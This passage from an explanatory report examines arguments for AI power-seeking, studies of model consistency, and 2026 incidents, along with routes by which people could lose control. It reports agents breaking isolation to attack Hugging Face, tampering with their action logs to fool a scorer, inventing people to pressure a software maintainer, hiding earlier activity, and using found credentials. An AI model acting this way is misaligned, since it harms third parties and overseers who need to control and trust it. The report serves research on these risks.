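In the purchasing example, if Dreamland has $m$ states and there are $k$ states outside it, the probability that the best final state is in Dreamland is $m/(m+k)$. With nine states outside, a system would accept an ordinary shutdown, which is a single state, 10% of the time. If the owner instead offered it a Dreamland with 91 states, it would enter 91% of the time. The same reasoning that implied resistance to shutdown now implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

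Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive answers. If they accept the prediction, developers have an easy way to remove the danger. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. In that case, the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

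The second answer is more believable. The 91 ways of counting sheep are all equally useless to a system that wants cheap screws, so it makes no sense to treat their rewards as independent random numbers. The states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to the system, including how many screws it can buy. Defenders can therefore still argue that an agent with goals about the outside world would usually prefer to stay there. But this argument depends on an assumption about the content of the agent's goals, and counting reward functions was meant to avoid such assumptions.

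### What random desires would lead to

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what an instrumentally rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds three biases, toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that give it more options later. These are only tendencies, and Clark quotes Gallow's conclusion that we should not give "better than even odds" to the agent promoting its own survival. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one item on Bostrom's list more directly, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

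In a reply to critics, Gallow adds that, for an agent with random desires that sticks to its plans, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. This is compatible with the $k/(k+1)$ result. Suppose there are ten complete plans, nine of which begin with staying on. Any one of the nine is as likely to beat the tenth as to lose to it, but the best of all ten will begin with staying on 90% of the time, because more plans begin that way. It is uncertain whether the actual world resembles this example. Gallow says that competing biases affect plans for seeking power, and that he isn't confident how an agent with random desires would choose.

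### When can anyone rank options by power?

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, and looks for a more general way to state it. He describes a position by the *lotteries* it makes available. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. His agents maximise expected utility, and their utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

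Suppose position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and more. An agent can never do worse in A, and for some utilities it will do better, so a random agent is more likely to choose A. If A extends the agent's choices in every direction, then whatever the agent wants, A offers a lottery better than any in B. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will then choose A, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

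This supports some of the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, the one over what happens without it. While it exists, it can usually get almost the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries, because an agent can always ignore it. More money or computing power may extend the agent's choices in every direction, though Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

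In most real choices, each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent.

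| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine good outcomes, one bad) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (one good outcome, nine bad) | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one disaster, while one that is hard to please would rather make the one outcome it hopes for more likely. Which power is greater depends on the agent's goals, so power is only a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs of positions can't be ranked.

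The prediction becomes firmer if one of the options is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This would give both agents in the table close to a 100% chance of a good outcome. That is far better than either of the lesser powers for the agent that is hard to please, and almost exactly as good as ruling out the one disaster for the agent that is easy to please. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. If future AI systems instead face many strong competitors, in a world where seeking power is risky and means giving up other desirable things, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

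### How capability changes the choice

Greater capability affects an agent's decision even if its goal stays the same. Suppose an agent can either stay within the limits that people have set, which gives it a utility of $u_{\text{stay}}$, or try to take control. The attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Success is worth $u_{\text{win}}$ to the agent and failure is worth $u_{\text{fail}}$. An agent that maximises expected utility will make the attempt if

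$$p\,u_{\text{win}} + (1-p)\,u_{\text{fail}} > u_{\text{stay}}.$$

Let success be worth 1 and failure, which leads to shutdown, be worth 0. If staying within its limits is worth 0.3 to the agent, it will try to take control once its chance of success exceeds 30%. A weak version with a 1% chance will cooperate, and a much more capable version with a 95% chance won't, though both want exactly the same thing. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent changes its behaviour for this reason. (Whether any agent could actually have such a high chance of success depends on how well people can defend themselves.)

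Greater capability can also make cooperation more attractive. A better negotiator gets cheaper screws without breaking any rules. If this raises the value of staying within its limits from 0.3 to 0.97, breaking them is no longer worthwhile, even with a 95% chance of success. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the goal. An agent that has to keep a warehouse stocked can achieve nearly all it wants with its present permissions, but one that wants as many digits of pi as possible can always gain from more resources.

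Knowledge also changes which position gives an agent more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three. Two of the three on the right are almost impossible to find, because each requires one particular action out of an enormous number. An agent has more usable options on the left if it knows neither of those actions, and more on the right if it knows both.

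Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER that accounts for an agent's limited abilities. In this environment, with rewards evenly spread between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 0.5, one that knows everything except the two hidden actions has 0.75, and one that knows everything has about 0.83. Watching a less capable agent could therefore mislead us about where a more capable one will go.

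An agent that values successfully taking control less than staying within its limits will not take control, however high $p$ is. An agent would have this preference if it cared enough about people remaining in charge, or if it had a strong enough aversion to the act of taking power. Tarsney sets such aversions aside in his proofs, but notes that if they are possible, nobody can be certain that an agent will choose greater power.

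### Goals that come from training

Thorstad bases his remaining objection on the fact that developers don't pick goals at random. An agent acts on the goals it has, so facts about versions of those goals with the values shuffled among the options don't predict what it will do. He compares helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, with robbing her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped these numbers, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the share of shuffled versions that favour a crime, but wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

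The theorem includes no model of training, so it supports no conclusion about an actual agent unless someone also shows that the agent's training could easily have given it the shuffled goals. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent with reasonably good training to conclude reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That relies on the agent acting on its moral understanding, and cheating by current models gives some reason to doubt that it would.

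Defenders can reply that training also removes many harmless goals. An agent with a random goal might achieve it best by being off, or might not need money or tools to achieve it. Customers wouldn't pay for a purchasing system with a goal like that. Developers want agents that finish long tasks, recover from setbacks and find the resources they need, and survival and resources are most useful to these agents. But developers can also reward an agent for staying within its permissions and accepting shutdown, which a random draw would not do. Training could therefore make power-seeking either more or less likely than the theorems suggest.

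Krakovna and Kramar took a step toward modelling this in 2023. Clark reports that they considered the goals an agent could have learned that are compatible with its training, and argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They proved this under certain assumptions and did not test it on trained systems. The result also depends on which goals are compatible with the training. If an agent had often been rewarded for letting people switch it off, in many different circumstances, fewer of those goals would presumably lead it to resist.

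This makes Thorstad's catastrophic claim, that a wide range of agents would seek such power, hard to defend from theory alone. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument about AI, because a single agent could be dangerous if it were capable enough. Tarsney writes that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be "more than enough to worry about".

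## Do present AI systems behave as the argument predicts?

The power-seeking theorems describe an agent that keeps pursuing one goal. A highly capable system might instead pursue one outcome on Monday and a conflicting one on Tuesday, and its abilities would then give it much less control than the argument implies. Some researchers have argued that competence itself forces an agent to be consistent, and others have measured how consistent language models are. In the summer of 2026, AI agents also did harmful things that nobody had asked for, and we can compare that behavior with the theory.

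### Does competence require consistency?

Suppose the purchasing system prefers oak to ash, ash to beech, and beech to oak. It has a stack of oak, and a dealer offers to swap the oak for beech for $10. The system accepts because it prefers beech. It then pays $10 to swap the beech for ash, and another $10 to swap the ash for oak. It now has the oak it started with and $30 less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

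The coherence argument starts from the idea that a highly capable agent wouldn't let this happen. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a version inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It uses four conditions on an agent's preferences, where any option may be a lottery over several outcomes:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
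- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance of C is high enough.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both options come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

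Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that meets all four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. If violating any of them exposes an agent to a sure loss, and capable agents avoid sure losses, then capable agents will act like expected-utility maximisers. The idealised agents in the power-seeking theorems would then be a reasonable model of advanced AI.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this argument fails at every step. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a smaller risk for its penny. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, goes further and denies that the theorems people usually cite support the coherence argument. For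 example, a buyer who can't rank a cheap, slow supplier against an expensive, fast one violates completeness, but can still avoid sure losses, for instance by refusing any offer worse than one already turned down.

Bales also doubts that competition would remove every inconsistency. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like the purchasing system's even when each director is consistent. Companies survive this, perhaps because outsiders can rarely exploit it. Someone who wants to cheat an AI system can also lie to it, and consistent preferences don't protect against lies. Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could put into something more useful, and exact maximisation takes an infeasible amount of computation if the agent represents the world in much detail. Bales suggests the weaker claim that development will push AI systems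 toward consistency, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them.

His last objection is that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. If the purchasing system values beech most at ten o'clock, ash at eleven and oak at noon, then its $30 bought what it valued. We can predict what an agent will do only if we know something about its goals. An AI that valued every win at chess, wherever and whenever it happened, would probably have a use for more resources. But that prediction depends on how much of space and time the goal covers, and the coherence argument doesn't establish that any AI will have such a goal.

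The argument for danger requires only that an agent work toward roughly the same outcome for long enough to matter, not that it maximise exactly. People have inconsistent preferences and still build dams and win wars. Researchers can test whether an AI system keeps working toward the same outcome.

### Stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model might favour whichever came first.

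They then looked for a single ranking that would explain each model's choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

in which the subscripts show the outcome that each figure belongs to, and $\Phi$ converts a distance on a standard bell curve into a probability. If the parrot's mean is 1 point higher than the alternative's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The more capable the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. (Mazeika and colleagues used scores on the MMLU knowledge exam to measure capability.)

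Circular preferences also became rare, appearing in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest models. A model that answered at random would produce them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three comparisons are circular.

Larger models also came closer to treating situations as means to an end. The utility they assigned to a situation reflected how likely it was to lead to a good or bad result, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option to which they assigned the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

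The content of these preferences bears on the mismatch premise. More capable models had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. So values do vary with capability among actual models, but the models were converging on one another, not necessarily on what people want. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, which counts against the prediction that they would seek power. They were also less willing to have their values changed in future, as Bostrom's list of instrumental goals would suggest, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't mean that present models actively resist such changes.

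All of this evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions. A model could learn a consistent ranking from its training text without that ranking guiding its actions, and models that say they would never cheat have gone on to cheat.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured performance instead of preference. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

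$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. They reason that an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal would fail consistently, so most of its error would be bias, while a "hot mess" AI would fail differently each time.

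Suppose a coding agent's program passes a particular test in eight attempts out of ten. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.2. The average result is 0.2 below a perfect score, so squared bias accounts for 0.04 of the error. The other 0.16 is variance, which makes the error-incoherence 80%. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so an agent that fails every time has an error-incoherence of zero. A high figure can therefore mean that a model rarely fails, and it doesn't imply that the model behaves erratically most of the time.

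The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were still more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as successful.

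Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones made fewer errors of every kind. The larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

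| | Mazeika and colleagues | Hägele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Chose between two described outcomes | Answered questions or repaired software, at least 30 times per task |
| Models | 23 language models | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family |
| Measure of consistency | How well one ranking explains the choices | Share of error that is systematic |
| More capable or larger models | More consistent, with under 1% circular preferences in the largest | More consistent on easy questions, often less on the hardest |
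| Longer reasoning or more actions | Not tested | Less consistent in every setting |

These results are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Choosing between two letters is a very short task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent on short, easy tasks. A system can also pursue a stable aim unreliably, just as a chess player who wants to win every game still blunders in different ways from game to game.

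Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results are good evidence against assuming that capable models will be reliable on long tasks. They are weaker evidence about misaligned goals, because nearly all the tasks had a clear correct answer and the researchers believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. The researchers worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

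Developers can also reduce variance by averaging the answers from several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues did this, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. This works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't repeat a real-world action several times and average the results.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. The investigators published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

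About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. An earlier account, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they broke in to steal the solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but held back because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the answers they had. A false belief therefore led them to gain a good deal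 of control over another company's systems, in an attack that was unnecessary even for their own purposes.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and they tended to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. A reader's comment on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes a passage about an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused.

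Some agents also tried to disguise what they had done. At least 20% of the agents METR examined showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% tampered with it in small experiments. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the people running the test.

Hundreds of agents divided up work and pursued a shared aim for days. That is more sustained than one might expect from a hot mess, although their coordination sometimes broke down and METR never saw them find a general way to fool the scorer. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

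The investigation had serious limitations. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes any missing information that is important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of them. The model made mistakes, and its reports often reflected the viewpoint of the agents they described.

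### Tests by the UK government

Later that month, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

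| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the person responsible into accepting it, but that person refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

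Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long series by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused things that earlier ones had left online. Because the actions were not independent, the table doesn't give a reliable misconduct rate for either model.

AISI identified no unsanctioned action in 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. A measure like Hägele and colleagues' would count conduct that appears in only some runs largely as variance. But in the worst run, the agent stuck to its plan, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent can be inconsistent from one run to the next and still pursue a harmful plan very consistently once it has started. This makes the "industrial accident" comparison less reassuring, because the faulty system in an industrial accident doesn't try to hide what it did.

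AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra against simulated maintainers of public software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The tests were entirely simulated, so no real project was at risk.

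### Bad goals, persistence or bad tests?

This behavior has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have had misaligned final goals that would also show up in other settings. They may have pursued their assigned tasks too persistently. Or the tests may have been so badly set up that almost any capable agent would have misbehaved.

There is little evidence of lasting misaligned goals, because AISI and METR both attribute the agents' conduct to an assigned task. AISI says the agents were trying to solve the challenge, and METR describes an effort to pass a test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is harder to explain this way. Many of these agents thought they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also said that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, and they may have come to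 pursue helping other agents for its own sake. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Excessive persistence explains more. OpenAI's own name for the main model involved describes it as highly persistent, and the agents kept looking for a way to pass after concluding that their tasks were impossible. But under this report's definition, an agent that will attack a company to get a passing score still has a misaligned goal, even if the goal lasts only as long as the task. The agents also sought access to other people's systems because access was useful, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The danger doesn't extend as far, though, because an agent whose goal ends with its task has less reason to plan years ahead.

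The software developer Simon Willison emphasises the test conditions, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

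Bad conditions don't explain all of the misbehavior. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly and misbehaved anyway. OpenAI's agents were told to use only one specified method, and they discussed that rule at length while trying to get around it. Outside tests, employers also set impossible tasks and forget to forbid things that no reasonable employee would do. A person who can't finish a job usually reports the problem, and agents could learn to do the same. In the earlier experiments, GPT-5 cheated far less once it could hand a faulty task back, which suggests that learning to report problems would help.

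On present evidence, persistence and faulty tests together explain these incidents better than a hidden final goal does. Repeating the tests with the same model could show how much each contributes. If the misconduct stopped when every task was solvable and agents could give up without penalty, the test conditions would be the main cause. Misconduct that continued across unrelated tasks and served the same end each time would be much stronger evidence of a misaligned final goal.

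### Why comparing two models isn't enough

Astra, the more capable model, completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap of 22.9 percentage points combines the effect of capability with the effects of differences in training, including what developers rewarded and which behaviour they tried to discourage. One comparison isn't enough to separate these effects, which could even have opposite signs, so we can't conclude that greater capability made Astra's conduct worse.

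The measure counts completed attacks, so it reflects both willingness and skill. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%, the results would almost exactly match those AISI reported, even though the models were equally willing to attack. Such results would still support the competence premise, since the more capable model did more damage with the same inclination, but they wouldn't show that capability changes an agent's goals.

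The Hugging Face breach is weak evidence that training affects how a model behaves. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to OpenAI's internal model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol. If the two were also similar in ability, a difference in training would be the likelier reason for any difference in conduct. But models of the same scale can differ in ability, and the 95% also depends on how many agents OpenAI ran with each model.

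A better test would vary capability while holding training as constant as possible. Researchers could compare models of different sizes trained on the same data with the same rewards, or give one model different amounts of time to think. They would also need to count attempts separately from successes.

### Signs of improvement

Some measures of conduct have improved as models have become more capable. Socket describes another simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's cases included reading other people's messages with a credential it had found and bypassing a safeguard on a live system. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. Astra behaved better than Sol in one test and worse in another, and neither result supports a general claim that more capable models behave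 better or worse.

In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". This is the developer's own judgement of a product it sells. A risk rating may also reflect a model's safeguards and the limits of its abilities, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean the model has good goals.

Better behaviour also can't rule out misaligned goals, because an agent like Bostrom's pi calculator might cooperate only while it is weak. But the argument becomes impossible to test if we treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as a disguise. Unlike patient schemers, the agents in July broke rules openly enough for investigators to read their reasons, and they took large risks to pass a test.

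## Could people stop a more capable agent with misaligned goals?

People regained control after both incidents in July 2026. In the most serious of AISI's cases, one person stopped the attack by refusing to accept a piece of code. The "no remedy" premise is that people would fail to stop or regain control of an agent much more capable than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure of this premise, and titled the relevant chapter of their book *We'd Lose*.

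A contest with misaligned AI would be between AI systems and human institutions. People own nearly all the world's land, factories and money, they have courts and armies, and they would be using AI themselves. Picturing one AI system against one person leaves out these advantages, which makes it easy to conclude that people couldn't stop a more capable agent.

### People with AI tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Like Henrich, they trace human power to accumulated knowledge and technology, and they expect AI to add to that power as earlier tools did. They compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

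They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. But they think few important tasks are like chess. When a task does require superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part, and people stay in charge of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the fear of AI involves two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems power and that power then leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but want to stop it from giving AI systems power by deciding what those systems are allowed to do. In a later essay, *A guide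 to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep limits on AI systems mainly out of self-interest. They argue that if a robot were told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Where customers can't judge safety, they rely on regulation, as happened with steamboats, mines and meatpacking.

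Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared AI agents with people who use AI tools that have no goals of their own. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. If people keep getting tools with each new AI ability, agents may never get far ahead of them.

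Grace lists some advantages an agent would still have. People may be unable to build an equivalent tool. An agent can also consider the final goal at every stage of a job, whereas a tool that does one part of the job has no access to that goal. Using one's own ability is also smoother than picking up a tool, though she thinks this matters mostly for quick, unimportant tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anybody making a large financial decision has time to get out a calculator.

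A smaller gap between AI systems and people would weaken the pressure to replace people, and governments could offset some of that pressure by subsidising human involvement. Employers would also have a reason to prefer people where trust matters, since they can't verify an AI system's goals.

### Speed, copies and competition

A person with a tool can keep up with an agent only while the person adds something. In chess, the person now mostly slows the tool down. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that if a business requires a human to approve every AI decision, either the human becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less safe competitor. They favour lighter supervision, such as audits, but their concession shows that competition can work against human control as well as for it.

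Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily people can trace the harm. After a car crash, investigators know which company's car was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where the harms are hard to attribute, competition has pushed companies toward heavier use of recommendation algorithms, and regulators have been slow to act. An agent that concealed its misconduct, as some did in July, would be more like the social media case.

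*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that the wish to get ahead of rivals may lead people to delegate more to AI agents, which in some circumstances could increase both the speed and the scale of military conflict. A general who expects the enemy's systems to react in seconds has a strong reason not to wait for human deliberation.

AI systems would also have the advantage that they can be copied, which increases the total amount of thinking they can do. Grace argues that their chance of taking over depends on this total and on how much of it serves their own goals. They would probably fail if together they were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but would probably succeed if they matched a million present-day civilisations. She notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even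 with von Neumann's help.

But a developer can copy a model, and nobody could copy von Neumann. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each of which thinks ten times as fast as a person and works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. They do as much thinking as

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times \frac{168}{40} = 420{,}000$$

people. This is more than the Manhattan Project's whole workforce, though much of that workforce was building factories, which no amount of thinking does by itself. The company would also choose what the copies worked on, so this labour would threaten people only if many copies turned to some other purpose at once.

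Copies of one AI model might conspire more easily than people would. Human conspirators have to find one another and hide their plans from everyone who disagrees, while copies share the same training and may respond to a situation in the same way. Hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face breach, but at least one refused and the agents sometimes failed to coordinate, so we can't assume copies will work together.

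The agents in that breach were supposed to be isolated, so it also shows a weakness in relying on limits outside the system. External limits protect people only while the agent can't change them, and many are software. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have AI too and can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. They think this often favours the defence, but the balance differs from field to field.

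An agent could also get past an institution by persuading someone inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test with £20 at stake, because the cost was small and people often give to charity anyway. Their prediction hasn't been disproved so far, mainly because nobody has tested it with serious stakes.

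### Three ways to lose control

People could lose control of events in at least three ways, and each depends on the earlier premises differently.

| Route | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | One system gets so far ahead that nobody can oppose it | A very large and fast gain in reach, a misaligned goal in that system, and a motive to take power |
| Combined influence | Many systems gain money and positions until people can no longer overrule them | A modest advantage that accumulates, and misaligned goals in many of the systems |
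| Step by step | People hand over work and decisions until they have little influence left | AI that does the work better or more cheaply, and institutions that stop serving people once they no longer need them |

In the first route, described by Good and Bostrom, a system improves itself until it is far beyond any rival. Grace objects that a feedback loop can be slow. Technology already helps people improve technology, and this has not produced an overnight explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because building and deploying powerful systems involves external bottlenecks, such as slow experiments, that better design can't remove.

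In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that the danger is real by comparing it to the imminent arrival of extraterrestrials who could enslave or destroy humanity and whose goals nobody can predict. Few people would find that situation acceptable, even though the extraterrestrials might come in peace. The comparison is a good reply to someone who dismisses the danger because the theory of power-seeking is unproven. But it doesn't help to establish the first route, because it assumes that the extraterrestrials already have overwhelming power.

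The second route is gradual. AI systems could earn money, invest it and gain influence until they had more money and influence than people did. Grace points out that this argument combines two assumptions. One is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later. The other is that the more intelligent party will gain on the other even if it starts with far fewer resources. People currently have almost all the control, so the first assumption favours them, and the argument has to rely on the second.

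A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth and people control the rest. If the AI systems' wealth grows by 10% a year and people's by 3%, the two will be equal after

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.10/1.03)} \approx 70 \text{ years}.$$

If the AI systems manage 30% a year instead, it takes about 20 years. Either way, the calculation assumes the systems keep what they earn. Grace thinks they may well not, because they would presumably work without wages and their owners would take the proceeds. A system with no legal rights would also be at a disadvantage in trade and politics.

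She adds that the argument seems to prove too much, because it also applies to corporations. A large company pursues goals that differ from most people's, can do far more than any individual, and seeks power. Companies cause real problems, but people mostly keep those problems in check. Anyone who makes the argument about AI therefore has to explain how AI differs. One answer is that companies consist of people, who work at human speed and can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. A company that replaced its staff with AI systems would lose these restraints, even if the systems did exactly what its directors wanted.

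### Giving up control step by step

The third route covers that possibility. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any hostile AI or any single transformative advance. As *Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarises the mechanism, AI systems would gradually outcompete people for roles in these areas. Institutions respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and audiences. As that need shrank, people would lose much of their ability to keep institutions in line with human values.

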